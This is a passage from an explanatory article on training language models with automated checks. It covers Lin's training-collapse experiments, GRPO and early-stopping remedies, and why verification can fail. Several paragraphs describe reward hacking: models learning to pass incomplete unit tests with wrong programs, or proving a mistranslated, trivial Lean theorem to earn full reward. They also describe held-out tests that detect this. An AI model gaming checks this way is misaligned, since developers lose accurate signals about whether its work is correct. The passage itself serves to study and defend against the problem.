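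The model had not simply learned to fool the tests, because the pass rate was the reward and a model exploiting the tests would have kept it high. Lin thinks training first strengthened useful habits the model already had, then narrowed its behaviour until it lost its broader ability to write working code. This is plausible, but Lin inferred it from the rise and fall in accuracy and did not measure how varied the programs were.

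The 81% peak may also be misleading. Each step tested 16 programs on a single randomly chosen problem, and 13 passes out of 16 is 81%. One easy problem could account for much of the peak.

Other results suggest the decline itself was real. Lin also trained models in a series of 20-step campaigns, each starting from the model the previous one produced. On separate test problems, average accuracy was 45.6% after three campaigns and 41.5% after five. After ten, the four models with published results scored between 0.9% and 18.1%, though the test problems may not have been exactly the same.

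Penalizing the model for moving too far from an earlier version did not prevent the collapse. It helped to continue from the best version of the model in each campaign and shorten the next campaign to end soon after the expected peak. Using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each program relative to the others written for the same problem, also helped.

| Training method | Average accuracy after ten campaigns | Runs |
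|---|---|---|
| Original method | 11.8% | 5 |
| Early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

The combination improved on GRPO alone in two of its three runs, but accuracy in the third fell from about 33% to zero in the final campaign. None of the averages exceeded the untrained model's 25% in Lin's evaluation, so the remedies reduced the damage but didn't produce a lasting improvement.

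Training with external rewards can avoid collapse, as it did when Shafayat and colleagues trained with the answer key. AlphaGo Zero's first three days of training also went smoothly. So the quality of the check and the stability of the training method are separate problems, and a developer has to solve both.

### Tests that miss mistakes

Lin's tests still detected failures as the programs got worse, but tests can also pass bad programs. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list, and every test uses a list in increasing order. A program that always returns the last number will pass, and training will make the model more likely to write it.

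Running the same tests again won't fix this. Suppose training on the 320 accepted answers from the opening example works perfectly. Then 89% of the new model's answers are right, and the other 11% contain the mistakes the check missed. If the check accepts the same answers every time, all of them will pass again, and another round of training will change nothing. If a different check accepted 95% of the right answers and only 5% of these errors, 99.4% of the answers it accepted would be right.

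The problem is worse on hard questions, where wrong answers that pass can easily outnumber right ones. Training then mainly teaches the model to pass the check. Song and colleagues saw a milder version when models judged answers in a knockout tournament. Each round generally improved accuracy less than the one before, because the surviving wrong answers were increasingly hard for the judge to detect.

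Formal proofs make such mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem in English. If a mistranslation makes the theorem trivial, a model can earn the full reward for proving the wrong thing.

One remedy is to require answers to pass several checks that tend to make different mistakes. When Song and colleagues required the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model's answers to pass three forms of self-check, the gap was 3.65 points, compared with 2.51 for the best single check. When the answers are programs, a developer can add random inputs to the tests and keep some tests out of training. If the pass rate rises on the training tests but not on the hidden ones, the model is probably learning to exploit the training tests.

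### Keeping rare right answers

Selection can also make a model's answers less varied. Over repeated rounds in Song and colleagues' experiments, the models became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. The researchers suggest that the models rejected some unusual correct answers, and that training then taught them to stop giving those answers.

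A check can select only from the answers a model produces. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 128 attempts will include at least one right answer 72% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that figure falls to 12%, so even a perfect check will usually reject every answer.

Several of the methods above help preserve variety. Zelikman and colleagues' hints supply examples for questions the model would otherwise never solve, and restarting each round from the original model limits how far repeated training can narrow its answers. Anthony and colleagues' network learned how much the search had explored each move, so it kept information about good alternatives as well as the chosen move. Anthony and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the data from all earlier rounds.

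Making the model's attempts more random can also help if the check is thorough enough. This backfired in *STaR* because the check ignored the reasoning and accepted answers that were right by luck. Lean checks every step of a proof, so a developer can let the model try many unusual approaches without rewarding bad reasoning.
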